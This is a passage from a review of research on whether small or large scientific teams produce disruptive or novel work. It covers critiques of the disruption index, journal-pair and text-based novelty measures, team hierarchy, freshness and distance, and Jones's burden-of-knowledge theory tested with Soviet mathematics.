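Lin, Yang and Wu proved a general version of this point in their reply. A reference gives a negative score only if more than half of the papers citing the work also cite that reference, so the reference needs more than half as many citations as the work itself. Many of the works that a famous paper cites are far less famous, and any with fewer than half its citations must give a positive score. Because the average weights every reference equally, many obscure references can outweigh one crucial predecessor.

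Suppose a paper has 80 citations and two references, one famous and one obscure. Of the 80 citing papers, 60 also cite the famous reference, as do 200 papers that don't cite the original paper, which gives a score of −0.14. Two of the 80 cite the obscure reference, as do ten papers that don't cite the original, which gives 0.84. The average, 1D, is 0.35, so the paper looks disruptive even though three quarters of the papers citing it also cite the famous reference. If the two papers citing the obscure reference also cite the famous one, and no other paper cites both references, D for the two references together is −0.14.

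Lin, Yang and Wu used the example of the 1995 paper on a Bose–Einstein condensate in sodium, which the 2019 study had also used to illustrate developmental work. Another group had produced a condensate in rubidium a few months earlier. Measured against the rubidium paper, which has more than 5,000 citations, the sodium paper scores −0.59. It scores +0.89 against an earlier paper on a magnetic trap, with about 350 citations, and +0.96 against one on an optical trap, with about 150. D for the whole paper is −0.55 and 1D is +0.61. The D score is more sensible, since physicists remember the sodium experiment for confirming and extending the rubidium result.

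To test whether the pattern held beyond one example, Lin, Yang and Wu checked 511 Nobel-winning papers. D was negative for 107 of them, and 1D was positive for 106 of those 107. Nobel papers were over-represented at both extremes of D, being three to six times as likely as ordinary papers to be strongly developmental and more than ten times as likely to be highly disruptive. A measure can therefore separate famous papers from ordinary ones without distinguishing development from disruption. When Lin, Yang and Wu dropped the minus signs from D, its score for picking out Nobel papers rose from 0.78 to 0.89, compared with 0.97 for 1D.

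Huang and Xie say that they don't equate citation impact with disruption, and that experts may recognise work for its influence or importance. The prize tests therefore show that 1D is very good at finding important papers, but not that it finds papers that displaced earlier work. Larger teams' papers collect more citations, so 1D could rise with team size for that reason alone. Huang and Xie also define a version that weights each reference by its citations, which would reduce the influence of obscure references. In the two-reference example, it would give about −0.10 instead of 0.35. But their results on team size use the unweighted version, so they don't show whether larger teams would still have an advantage under the weighted one.

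### Are large teams more developmental, or small teams more disruptive?

Lin, Yang and Wu then tested whether the original finding holds when reference lists are the same length. Using 9.4 million journal articles from 1900 to 2015, they compared papers within groups that had exactly 20, 30 or 40 references. In each group, papers with several authors were more likely than solo papers to fall in the bottom 5% of D, and the difference was largest for teams of ten or more.

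This comparison is cleaner than deleting references because it leaves every list as its authors wrote it. It also covers lengths at which, according to Huang and Xie, D barely changes with the number of references. Reference length is therefore unlikely to explain the result. Lin, Yang and Wu also report no consistent relationship between D and list length at a given team size, which contradicts Huang and Xie's finding that D falls steeply as short lists get longer. The two studies selected different papers, but neither study explains the conflict.

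However, papers in the bottom 5% of D are strongly developmental, so the test shows only that large teams produce more than their share of such papers. It doesn't cover the top 5%, where the 2019 study found solo papers to be over-represented. A group can be over-represented at both ends, as Nobel papers are. Highly cited papers tend to have scores further from zero in either direction, and large teams write more of them, so large teams could produce more of both the strongly developmental and the strongly disruptive papers. Lin, Yang and Wu didn't hold citations constant in this test, so this remains possible. Their result supports the claim in their title that large teams develop science, but it is not evidence that small teams disrupt it.

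### Do scientists agree with D?

If D measures what its name suggests, it should roughly match the judgments of people who know the work. *Is groundbreaking research disruptive?* (Leibel, Tekles and colleagues, 2026) used a survey in which scientists at Norwegian institutions rated their own papers from 2015 to 2018. The researchers could calculate D for 1,214 papers by 459 scientists, who had called 327 of the papers groundbreaking. Among papers by the same scientist, with year, field, type of contribution and number of references held constant, those called groundbreaking had lower D scores than the rest. The difference was close to zero with the version of D that requires five shared references.

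The survey left "groundbreaking" undefined, and authors may misjudge their own work. Most of them used the word only for papers they also rated as both novel and important, but a paper can be both without making earlier work obsolete. Leibel and colleagues describe an analysis of 335 articles behind *Science* magazine's Breakthrough of the Year, in which 77% answered a known question in line with existing theory and only 11% challenged the earlier literature. That would explain why *Science* breakthroughs rank so low on D in Huang and Xie's test. It also makes the low ranking weaker evidence against D, since breakthroughs may mostly be developmental.

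Other comparisons with expert opinion give mixed results. D scores agreed with some experts' ratings of novelty and with the lists of disruptive papers that Wu and colleagues collected. But most of the highest-scoring papers in one journal, *Scientometrics*, turned out on inspection not to be landmarks. D is also noisy in ordinary use. Half of the Norwegian scientists' papers scored between −0.005 and 0, so a few citations could change their ranking.

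The index has entered policy debates despite these doubts. Cui and colleagues (2026) argued in *Science* that disruption declines with academic age and linked this decline to the absence of mandatory retirement. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026) rejects the use of D for such claims.

### Has science as a whole become less disruptive?

Researchers also dispute whether average D has fallen over time. *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) reported a steep fall since the 1950s across 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. This dispute matters for team size because teams grew over the same period and the small-team finding also relies on D.

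*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) traced the fall in measured disruptiveness to missing data. Any cited work with no references on record scores 1. A fault in the plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of 1 from the 2023 study's charts, although they remained in its averages. Most papers with that score had no references on record, but in random samples of works with none recorded, 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did have references in the original documents. These gaps were more common in older records, so early science looked more disruptive than it was.

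When Holst and colleagues removed the works with a score of 1, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank considerably for patents. In a separate database, their model explained 15% of the variation in D. Adding one variable, whether a paper had any references on record, raised that share to 95%.

*Nature* published a version of this critique on 12 August 2026 under a softer title, in which the artefacts "can partially drive" the measured decline. Vincent Ginis, who led the research, told his university, Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB, 2026), that the correction doesn't mean science has become more groundbreaking. His point is that the 2023 study is not a reliable basis for claiming either a rise or a decline.

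Park, Leahey and Funk replied in the same issue, having already answered the critique in a preprint, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). According to INSEAD, the business school where Park works, they reran the analysis with their critics' data, exclusions and statistical model and still found a large decline. They also found that one in five works in the critics' sample was not research. These included editorials, obituaries and children's books, which by their nature have no references and which the 2023 study had excluded. INSEAD compares the remaining decline to the gap in D between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate. That comparison is hard to interpret because D separates Nobel papers from ordinary ones only moderately well.

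The dispute is partly about databases. The Economist reports that Park considers SciSciNet, which is free, much more prone to missing references than Web of Science, the commercial database used in the 2023 study. Holst says his team reconstructed the study's use of Web of Science and the critique still holds, but Funk says they did the reconstruction wrongly. Petersen and his co-authors set a minimum of ten references, controlled for citation inflation, and found that D had risen slightly since 2006, by 0.06 standard deviations. A large fall in average D is therefore unreliable evidence that science has slowed down.

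Missing references could distort comparisons of team size in the same way, since older papers have smaller teams and more gaps in their records. But they can't be the whole explanation. Huang and Xie excluded papers with fewer than five references and, before they balanced the lists, still found that D fell as teams grew. Leibel and Bornmann used only papers with complete records and also found a small fall.

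### What remains of the small-team advantage

Small teams probably have a slight advantage on the standard index. The best evidence is Leibel and Bornmann's set of 60 analyses, which compare papers by the same people, allow a decade or more for citations and use complete records. Assuming each added author has the same effect, their average estimate puts a paper with ten authors about 0.08 standard deviations below a solo paper. Petersen and his co-authors found a difference of similar size favoring larger teams, over a wider range of team sizes. Differences this small could easily arise because small and large teams take on different kinds of project.

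The evidence that large teams are more disruptive is weaker, because it depends either on deleting references in a way that favours larger teams or on a measure that rises with a paper's citations. Comparing 1D among papers with equal numbers of citations would show how much of its rise with team size reflects disruption.

An average can also hide differences among the rare papers that matter most. In the strongest result from 2019, solo papers were about six times as likely as ten-author papers to be among the most disruptive 5%. None of the later analyses reports how that gap changes when reference lists are the same length. Lin, Yang and Wu could test this on the 9.4 million articles they already have, by counting papers in the top 5% as they did for the bottom.

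Counting uncited papers also narrows the gap. Huang and Xie found that 39% of solo papers in OpenAlex have no citations, compared with 14.5% of papers by ten or more authors. These studies leave uncited papers out because their D is zero by definition. As a rough estimate, if those shares are applied to the 2019 figures, about 5.2% of all solo papers, cited or not, would be highly disruptive, against 1.2% of papers with ten authors. The advantage falls from about six to one to a little over four to one, before any correction for the length of reference lists.

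## Which teams produce new ideas when novelty is measured in other ways?

The disruption index depends on what later authors cite, so a paper's score can change for reasons unrelated to its ideas. Other researchers measure novelty from the paper itself, by how unusual its combination of sources is or how much its text differs from earlier work. Larger teams combine sources in more unusual ways than solo authors, at least up to a moderate size, but their texts differ less from earlier work. Novelty also varies among teams of the same size, depending on who is in them and how they divide the work.

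### Unusual pairs of journals

New ideas often come from combining knowledge that others have kept apart. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi and colleagues (2013) measured how unusual such combinations were in 17.9 million papers from Web of Science. For each paper, they took every pair of works in the reference list and recorded the two journals that published them. They then counted how often each pair of journals appeared across all papers from that year and compared the count with the number expected by chance. They estimated that number by shuffling the citations by computer while keeping each paper's number of references and citations the same.

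The score for a pair of journals, called z, is how many standard deviations the real count lies above or below the average shuffled count. In 1980 the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 when paired with *Experientia*, because authors cited the two together far more often than chance would predict. Its score with *Life Sciences* was −17.67, so citing both was an unusual combination.

A paper with 20 references has 190 pairs, each with its own score. Uzzi and his co-authors reduced these scores to two numbers. The median measures how conventional the paper's sources are overall, and the 10th percentile measures how unusual its rarer combinations are. They counted a paper as novel if its 10th percentile was below zero, meaning that at least about a tenth of its pairs were rarer than expected by chance. This test isn't demanding, and about 41% of papers from the 1980s and 1990s passed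 it. In the 20-reference paper, a single reference to an out-of-place journal can be enough, because it belongs to 19 of the 190 pairs, which is a tenth.

The share of novel papers rose with team size, from 36.1% for solo authors to 39.8% for pairs and 49.7% for three or more authors. Median scores hardly differed between the groups, so teams were adding a few unusual combinations to an otherwise ordinary set of sources. Papers with this mixture were also the most successful, with 9.1% reaching the top 5% by citations, compared with 2.1% of papers that had neither a conventional median nor an unusual tail.

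The score depends on which journals a paper cites, not on what it argues. A startling proof could score as conventional because it cites only mathematics journals, and a routine medical paper could score as novel because it cites a computing manual. The 2013 study also put all teams of three or more into one group, so its figures don't show whether a team of 30 does better than a team of three.

### Does size matter, or variety?

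Lee, Walsh and Wang (2014), in *Creativity in scientific teams*, looked at larger teams more closely. They surveyed US scientists about the project behind one of their papers from 2001 to 2006 and matched the answers with citation records. Their main sample had 1,493 papers, all with at least two authors. They scored novelty with a simpler version of the journal-pair method, which compares the real count with the expected one directly:

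commonness = (N_ij × N) / (N_i × N_j)

Here N is the number of journal pairs in all of a year's papers, N_i and N_j are the numbers of pairs that include journal i and journal j respectively, and N_ij is the number that include both. Suppose there are a million pairs, of which 10,000 include the first journal and 5,000 include the second. We would expect the two journals to be paired 50 times by chance. If they are paired 200 times, commonness is 4, and if they are paired five times, it is 0.1. The researchers took the 10th percentile of each paper's values and reversed the scale, so that rarer combinations scored higher.

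Novelty rose with the number of authors up to about seven and then fell. The downturn was only weakly significant, though, and it disappeared when Lee and colleagues counted everyone who had worked on the project, including technicians and students who were not authors. The same curve also appeared in a simpler analysis of all 9,428 papers they had originally sampled, and the 2019 study by Wu and colleagues found a similar peak at about ten people. Some downturn is plausible, but the best size is uncertain. The chance of reaching the top 1% by citations, by contrast, kept rising with team size.

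The survey also recorded the fields of up to seven co-authors. The researchers used these to calculate field variety, the chance that two random draws from the team give people from different fields. It is 0 for a team of chemists and 0.5 for a team of two chemists and two biologists. They measured task variety by asking how strictly the team had divided the work and how much of it other groups had done.

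Variety accounted for nearly all of the link between size and novelty. The coefficient on the logarithm of team size fell from 0.27 to 0.02 when the researchers controlled for variety. Without that control, doubling the number of authors went with a rise in novelty of about 0.09 standard deviations. Moving from a single-field team to one split evenly between two fields went with a rise of about 0.28 standard deviations, even with size and task variety held constant. On this evidence, a fifth chemist would add little to a team of four chemists, but a biologist might add something. The original size estimate was imprecise, though, so the fall to 0.02 is less striking than it looks.

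Reference lists complicate this measure too. In the survey sample, novelty was more strongly correlated with the number of references (0.36) than with team size (0.19), and larger teams had longer lists. Lee and colleagues held the number of references constant. Uzzi and his co-authors did not adjust for it in the shares they report for solo authors, pairs and larger teams, so longer lists may explain part of the advantage of teams. If so, long lists would raise large teams' scores on this measure while lowering their scores on D.

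With novelty held constant, larger teams were more likely to produce a paper in the top 1% by citations, but more varied teams were not. Lee and colleagues suggest that each additional author brings a network of colleagues who hear about the work. A lab that judged its teams by citations might therefore conclude that larger teams are better even if the extra members contributed no new ideas. *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, however, links unusual mixes of backgrounds to highly cited biomedical papers. Its strongest predictor was how far a team's members had moved from their usual fields for the paper. The two results are compatible, since mixed teams may earn more citations by writing more novel papers.

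### Measuring novelty from the text

Researchers can also compare what papers say. A language model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that papers on similar subjects get similar numbers and the distance between two embeddings shows how much the papers differ. *A Semantic Geometry for Uncovering Paradigm Dynamics via Scientific Publications* (2026) found that papers by larger teams stayed close to earlier work, while papers by smaller teams tended to lie further from it. As teams grew, a larger share of their papers consolidated an existing line of research and a smaller share explored a new one.

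This and the journal-pair results can both be true, though they seem to contradict each other. A large team may bring one unfamiliar technique to a familiar problem. Its reference list would contain some unusual journal pairs, as Uzzi and his co-authors found, while its text would still resemble previous papers on that problem. A small team that chooses a new problem could cite the same journals as everyone else in its field.

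*Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a text embedding cannot fully separate an idea from the language used to express it. A paper with an ordinary idea and unusual vocabulary can therefore look novel, and large teams may look less novel only because they write in a more standard style.

*Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia* (2026) describes findings on team size and novelty as inconsistent, probably in part because studies measure novelty differently. Li, Lin and Wu (2025) compared unusual combinations with D across 49 million works from 1960 to 2024. Works with more unusual combinations tended to have lower D scores. This held across fields, periods and team sizes, and also when the researchers compared versions of the same paper. Because the two scores measure different things, the journal-pair results neither confirm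 nor refute the claim that small teams are more disruptive.

### Flat, new and remote teams

Three studies compared teams by features other than size. In *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) studied how many members share the leading roles. In *The critical role of fresh teams in creating original and multi-disciplinary research*, Zeng, Fan and colleagues (2020) looked at whether members had worked together before. In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, Lin, Frey and Wu (2022) compared teams in one city with teams spread over several. All three studies use D for at least one result. Lingfei Wu, who co-wrote the 2019 study, also co-wrote two of these.

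| Feature | Study | Data | Results that use D | Results that don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat or hierarchical | Xu and colleagues | 16.4 million papers, 1950–2015 | Development index (D with its sign reversed) | Unusual pairs of keywords, citations, papers per author |
| New or repeat collaborators | Zeng and colleagues | 482,566 physics papers, 1893–2010 | D | Variety of the papers that cite the work |
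| One city or several | Lin, Frey and Wu | 20.1 million papers, 1960–2020, and 4.1 million patents, 1976–2020 | Share of works with D above zero | New scientific terms, who conceived the research |

**Hierarchy.** Some journals require authors to state what each of them did. Xu and colleagues collected 89,575 of these statements from four journals and found that the activities fell into leading roles, such as conceiving, designing and writing, and supporting roles, such as collecting data or commenting on drafts. The L-ratio is the share of authors with a leading role. A team of ten with four leaders has an L-ratio of 0.4, close to the average in the four journals.

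The researchers then trained a model on these statements to estimate the L-ratio of papers that had none. Flatter teams were more likely to write papers in the top 10% for unusual keyword pairs, a measure that correlates at about 0.75 with the journal-pair score. Their papers also scored lower on the development index. Both results held after the researchers controlled for team size, career age and funding, and when they compared papers by the same person.

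The evidence for novelty is weaker than the evidence for development. A companion paper, *Quantifying hierarchy in scientific teams* (2022), reports that adding the L-ratio increased the variance explained by its model by 167% for the development index but by only 17% for novelty. The L-ratio is also a flawed measure of hierarchy because it is estimated partly from team size and the authors' seniority, and the estimates correlate at only 0.66 with the ratios that authors reported. Some of the apparent effect of hierarchy may therefore come from effects of size or age that the controls did not fully remove.

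If the effect is real, managers can use it without hiring or dismissing anyone, by giving junior members a share of the leading roles. But lead authors published less in flatter teams, although supporting authors published more. Papers from flat teams also had fewer citations after ten years, and overtook the others only when the researchers counted citations from more than 20 years after publication.

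**New collaborators.** Zeng and colleagues defined a team's freshness as the share of members who had never written a paper with anyone else in the team. If two members of a team of four have published together and the other two have never published with anyone in the team, freshness is 0.5. D rose with freshness among papers with two, four and eight authors. D fell with size among teams with no new members, as it did overall in the 2019 study, but rose with size among teams made up entirely of new collaborators.

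Zeng and colleagues suggest that larger teams score lower on D partly because they are less fresh. All members were new to each other in 54% of two-author teams but only 4.6% of eight-author teams. Little evidence supports the rising trend at the larger sizes, since only about 320 of the 6,965 eight-author papers came from entirely new teams. If new teams also cite fewer earlier works, the dispute over reference lists applies to this result as well.

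Their second measure, which does not use D, lists the papers that cite a work in order of date and calculates the share of neighbouring pairs with no other reference in common. A high share suggests that readers in different areas are using the work. This measure also rose with freshness, even among papers with about the same D. However, it measures how widely people used a paper, so it can miss new ideas that stay within one specialty.

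*Beginner's Charm* (Kamal and Baten, 2025) examined more than 28 million articles from 1971 to 2020 and found that teams with a larger share of first-time authors made more unusual combinations of earlier work, a more direct measure of novelty than D. These teams also scored higher on D. Zeng and colleagues similarly found higher D scores among teams whose members had shorter careers. Beginners may be less attached to a field's assumptions, or they may join projects that someone else has already chosen for being unusual.

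**Distance.** Among papers whose authors were in the same city, 28% had D above zero, compared with 22% when the average distance between authors was more than 600 km. Most of that gap reflects other differences between the teams. After Lin, Frey and Wu controlled for field, period, team size, career age and the authors themselves, among other things, the figures were 20.4% and 19.5%. In the same kind of regression, each extra author was associated with a fall of about 1.5 percentage points, more than the 0.9-point gap between same-city and remote teams.

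Papers that cite only the references cannot change the sign of D, so counting only whether D is above zero avoids one of its faults. But a longer reference list can turn a positive score negative, and the researchers did not control for its length. They also measured novelty without D. The share of papers that introduced a new scientific term fell by a fifth, from 0.40% for teams in one city to 0.32% for remote teams. The share of patents that introduced a new technology code barely fell, from 3.33% to 3.22%.

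The effect on who conceived the research was larger. Lin, Frey and Wu followed 21,373 scientists who had worked in both single-city and remote teams. These scientists helped conceive the research in 63% of cases in single-city teams and 51% in remote ones, while their part in performing experiments hardly changed. In remote teams, but not in single-city ones, two authors were less likely to have conceived the work together if their citation counts differed greatly. *Disentangling the collaboration premium* summarises research that points the same way, finding that international teams produce highly cited but more conventional work.

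### Does the structure of collaboration explain the effect of size?

Zheng and Hou (2025), in *Synergy, not size*, claim that team size matters mainly because it affects how well people collaborate. They analysed 14.3 million papers in 19 fields from 1960 to 2020 and gave each team size (number of authors) in each field a "synergy factor". They used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things passes through a third. The synergy factor accounted for 74.8% of the link between team size and disruption in computer science, 81.5% in physics and 84.4% in biology. In art, history, political science and sociology, the effect through synergy ran opposite to the direct effect of size.

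However, R(g) contains no information about how any team collaborated. Zheng and Hou assume that scientists settle on the team sizes that suit them, so that a common team size must be one that works well. They calculate p(g), the share of all author places in a field that belong to papers with g authors. Their equations then amount to

R(g) = g × p(g) / Σ p(x)²

where the sum runs over all team sizes x. Take a field with 20 solo papers and 40 papers by pairs, which makes 100 author places. Solo papers have a share of 0.2 and pairs have 0.8, so the sum is 0.68. R is 0.29 for one author and 2.35 for two. Every pair in the field gets 2.35, whether the two worked together brilliantly or barely spoke. Zheng and Hou then smooth these values with a curve that has one term for the benefits of size and another for its costs.

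Within a field, the synergy factor therefore depends only on team size. The analysis treats the direct effect of size as linear, so R(g) captures any curvature in the relationship. The result shows that disruption does not change by the same amount with each added author. Because two teams of the same size in the same field always have the same synergy factor, the analysis cannot show that synergy matters instead of size. Zheng and Hou acknowledge that they inferred the factor from publication patterns and did not measure collaboration directly.

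The outcome is also a version of D that requires five shared references and counts citations for five years. The previous section covers disputes over both choices.

Other parts of the study do compare teams of the same size. Papers with at least one "key author", someone in the top 10% of their field for past disruption, citations or output, had D scores 561% higher than other papers, a large percentage because the other papers' average is close to zero. In a matched comparison, the difference was 0.0149 on a scale from −1 to +1. Authors whose earlier papers had been disruptive raised the score by about 0.015, while highly cited authors lowered it by about the same amount. This fits Leibel and Bornmann's finding that D varies much more between people than between team sizes, although authors may also carry citing habits from one paper to the next.

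Zheng and Hou also sorted the papers into four groups by team make-up. The group with the most varied teams, averaging 4.6 authors, made the most unusual combinations of journals. The group with the highest disruption averaged 1.7 authors and had the most key authors. This fits the negative correlation between the two measures.

### Which results come near to a causal test?

None of these researchers assigned people to teams, so the kind of work may have influenced who joined the team. Zeng and colleagues note that someone with an original idea might look for new people to pursue it. Lee and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by dropping projects that had gone largely as planned, since scientists in the remaining projects were less likely to have chosen the team with the final result in mind. Team variety was still associated with novelty in those projects, although the downturn above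 seven authors was no longer statistically significant. A scientist with an adventurous plan might still choose a mixed team, even if the project later took another direction.

Xu et al. and Lin, Frey and Wu each compared papers by the same people. As in the 2019 study, this controls for stable differences between scientists but not for differences between the projects they take on.

Lin, Frey and Wu came closest to a causal test by following groups who kept working together after some members had moved. Among 15,294 pairs of scientists who had collaborated both in the same city and at a distance, the two conceived the research together in 33.5% of cases when they shared a city and 28.3% when they did not. The difference remained after controls for field, period and team size. Among 2,343 groups of three or more, the figure was 21.6% in the same city and 17.8% at a distance.

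Because the people are the same before and after, neither their ability nor their willingness to work together can easily explain the fall. Their careers may have changed, though. A student who leaves to set up her own laboratory may take a different part in joint papers even if it is next door. The test also measures who thought of the research, not how new it was. The evidence that distance changes the division of work is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes the results less original.

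## Why do researchers need larger teams than they used to?

Teams drawn from several fields combine ideas in more unusual ways, and people may form them because nobody can learn all those fields alone. The economist Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote the 2007 study of the growth of teams, argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) that each generation must learn more than the last before it can add anything new. People respond by studying for longer and mastering a narrower area, so they have to work together. If he is right, splitting a team of eight into four pairs could leave each pair without expertise that its project needs, even if small teams score well for disruption.

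### How accumulated knowledge leads to larger teams

Someone who wants to discover something new in a topic first has to learn much of what others have already found. The distance to the frontier, D, is the training time this takes for one topic. A newcomer also chooses a breadth, b, the number of topics to master. Jones (2008), in *Age and Great Invention*, writes the total training time, E, in its simplest form as

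E = b × D

More training improves a person's later work but leaves fewer years in which to do it. Jones assumes that innovators choose the training time that maximises their lifetime contribution,

f(E) × [the sum of g(a) over every age a from E to T]

Here f(E) is the value that training of length E adds to a person's work, g(a) is the person's ability at age a from other sources, such as talent and health, and T is the age at which the career ends. A person does best to keep studying until another year of training would add no more to their work over the rest of their career than they would lose by not working that year. As knowledge accumulates, newcomers need more training to reach the frontier, so they do better to study for longer.

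Suppose each topic takes three years to learn and a chemist trains for six years, mastering two. A project that draws on six topics needs three people like her. A generation later, each topic takes four years to learn. Mastering two would take eight years, but her successor trains for seven and masters one and three-quarters. Three people like him would cover only five and a quarter topics, so the same project now needs four.

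The model therefore predicts that, over time, people will make their first invention later, specialise more and work in larger teams. At any one time, it predicts more specialisation and larger teams in deep fields, where D is large, than in shallow ones. Training time need not differ between fields, because someone who covers half as many topics in a field twice as deep needs no more study. Students also choose their field, so one that required many extra years for the same reward would probably attract fewer of them.

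### What patents show

Jones's 2008 paper summarises his findings on a large number of individual inventors, using US patents from 1975 to 2000. The age at which inventors received their first patent rose by about a year and a half over the period, a rate of six years per century. The number of inventors per patent rose by more than 10% per decade. Inventors also became substantially less likely to switch technological areas from one patent to the next, which Jones used as a measure of specialisation.

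Inventors in deeper areas of knowledge were more specialised and worked in larger teams, but they were hardly any older when they received their first patent. Jones calls the finding about age surprising. He presents these facts before the model that explains them, so the model's agreement with them is weaker evidence than if he had made the predictions first.

Each trend could have another cause, so his argument relies on two of them together. Since D = E / b, people who train for longer and still cover fewer topics must face a greater distance to the frontier. This inference assumes that the years before a first patent are spent learning, but some may be spent waiting for a job or a grant. For example, *Scientific progress despite irreproducibility* (2017) reports that close to 18% of the principal investigators funded by the US National Institutes of Health in 1980 were 36 or younger,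 compared with about 3% in 2010. The paper considers specialisation a very likely cause, but the share would also fall if more biologists finished training at 32 and then waited until 40 for their first grant.

### The age at which people do their best-known work

Jones also studied the ages at which 544 Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry, medicine and economics did their key research, and at which 286 great inventors listed in two almanacs of technology made their inventions. The average age rose by about six years over the twentieth century, or about eight years after he controlled for field and country of birth.

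Some of this increase could simply reflect an older population. If a country has more 50-year-olds and fewer 25-year-olds, more of its discoveries will come from 50-year-olds even if neither group has changed. Jones separated the two effects by writing the probability that a person of age a made a given discovery as

P(a) = p(a) × x(a) / Σ p(k) × x(k)

where p(a) is the share of the population aged a, x(a) is the average innovative potential of people that age, and the sum runs over all ages k. He took the population shares from the US census, so he estimated x only for American innovators. An ageing population accounted for about 40% of the eight-year rise and changes in potential for the other 60%.

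Innovators' potential changed almost entirely at the start of their careers. They became active at about 23 in 1900 and about 31 in 2000, and their peak moved from around 30 to nearly 40. They did not make up for the late start by producing more in later life, so Jones estimates that their lifetime potential fell by 30%. Losing eight years from a career that runs from 23 to 65 would reduce it by only 19% if every year were equally productive. The estimated loss is larger because potential declines later in life, so the lost years would have been more productive than average.

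Other counts also show discoverers getting older. In physics, people under 40 made 78% of the major breakthroughs in 1934 but 19% after 2000, according to WFIU (2019), a public radio station in Indiana. *From North American hegemony to global competition for scientific leadership?* cites research finding that laureates' age at the time of their prize-winning work rose by about ten years over the century. Jones found a smaller rise, though his figures include inventors and economists.

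Longer training seems to explain part of the delay. Laureates received their highest degree about four years later at the end of the century than at the start, which is roughly half the delay in becoming active. Jones also used the two world wars to check whether people can skip training. Future laureates who were between their first degree and their doctorate when a war broke out finished the doctorate about two years later than others, so they made up the interrupted study afterwards. Those whose training the Second World War interrupted also made their great discoveries two to three years later, but the First World War had little effect on the age of discovery. This suggests that training is necessary, but it doesn't show that the amount to learn has grown.

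### The release of Soviet mathematics

A more direct test of the theory needs an event that suddenly adds to what people must learn in some fields but not others. The end of the Cold War was such an event for mathematics. The Soviet government had restricted its mathematicians' travel and publication abroad, and few Western researchers read Russian. Soviet mathematicians were far ahead in some subfields, so Western researchers in those subfields had much more to learn after 1990. In 1990, Persi Diaconis of Harvard University told the New York Times that a problem had stumped him for 20 years, and that a Soviet mathematician had told him colleagues at home had done a lot of work on such problems.

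Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2016), in *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry*, found that teams grew more in the subfields where the Soviets had been strongest. The article's 2013 working paper, *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, covers 563,462 papers in theoretical mathematics from 1970 to 2010. It leaves out every paper with a Soviet author, so new partnerships with Soviet colleagues cannot explain the result. It mainly compares the three subfields with the highest ratio of Soviet to American papers in the late 1980s, which include partial differential equations, with the three with the lowest, which include commutative algebra.

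| Subfields | Authors per paper before 1990 | Authors per paper after 1990 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three strongest in Soviet work | 1.34 | 1.78 | 33% |
| Three weakest in Soviet work | 1.26 | 1.55 | 23% |

Teams grew in both groups, so the researchers subtracted the second group's growth from the first's (difference-in-differences). Teams in the Soviet-strong subfields grew by an extra 8%, or about 0.13 authors per paper. Agrawal and colleagues calculate that this extra growth makes up 24% of the total rise in team size in those subfields. They decline to call this a lower bound because the calculation depends on many other assumptions.

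The timing and the citations support their explanation. The gap in team size between the two groups was stable from 1971 to 1990 and then widened. In a sample of 1,012 papers from leading journals, citations of Soviet journals also rose by about 0.4 more references per paper in the Soviet-strong subfields than in the other group. However, the gap took about eight years to become statistically significant and was still growing in 2010. A slow response makes sense if the burden falls mainly on people still in training, but it also leaves time for other changes to affect the result.

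Newcomers do seem to account for most of the increase in specialisation. The researchers counted the sub-areas in which each author had published over the previous five years. After 1990 this number fell by 7% more in the Soviet-strong subfields than in the others, and by 6% more among authors five years into their careers. When they followed the same people over time, the difference was only about 1%. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) also found that established contributors' breadth changed only modestly while teams grew and paper topics narrowed. People who have already trained seem to keep roughly the same breadth, so a field becomes more specialised mainly as new people enter it.

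The result depends on which subfields are compared. When Agrawal and colleagues compared the ten subfields where Soviet research was strongest with all the others, the extra growth fell to about 4%. When they used the full ranking of 33 subfields, the effect was positive but no longer statistically significant. Because the main comparison includes only six subfields, an unrelated trend in one or two of them could account for a good part of the 8%.

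The Soviet collapse also led mathematicians to emigrate, which increased competition for jobs and journal space. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, found that Americans whose research overlapped with the Soviets' became less productive and more often moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing. This competition might have led mathematicians to share projects to spread their risks, even if they had no more to learn. To test this, Agrawal and colleagues looked at journals based in Japan, where few Soviet mathematicians had settled. Teams in subfields where the Soviets had been strong grew by an extra 7% in those journals, and by an extra 10% in the Japanese journals without an international ranking. The 2016 article also reports that the effect outside the United States was unrelated to how many Soviet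 scholars lived locally. Competition is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, although the researchers don't rule it out.

This study is the best evidence that having more to learn makes teams larger. But it measures the response to a sudden increase in knowledge, and people may absorb a gradual increase without needing as many collaborators.

### Other reasons why teams have grown

Most explanations for the growth of teams don't involve learning, and several are probably true at once. FREE Policy Briefs points to cheaper travel and communication, and cites research showing that universities collaborated more after they joined Bitnet, a forerunner of the internet. But teams were already growing in the 1950s, long before such networks existed. Cheap communication should also encourage specialisation, because narrow experts can find partners more easily. In Jones's equation, people who specialise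 more while D stays the same need less training, so they should start their careers earlier, but the patent records show them starting later.

The need to share costly equipment cannot explain why teams have grown in mathematics, but it probably matters a great deal in other fields. *Scientific teams and institutional collaborations* found that the average number of authors on papers from 110 leading US universities grew by 50% between 1981 and 1999. Of the 12 fields studied, mathematics had the smallest teams and some of the slowest growth, while physics and astronomy had the fastest growth. Agrawal and colleagues therefore warn that the 24% figure may be too high for fields that depend on expensive machines.

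Customs and incentives also affect team size. Laboratories may now give authorship to people they would once have thanked in the acknowledgements. Researchers who need more publications for promotion may join several projects so that one failure hurts less. Grant programmes, including the European Union's, have encouraged international teams, and more scientists abroad now have doctorates and can join them.

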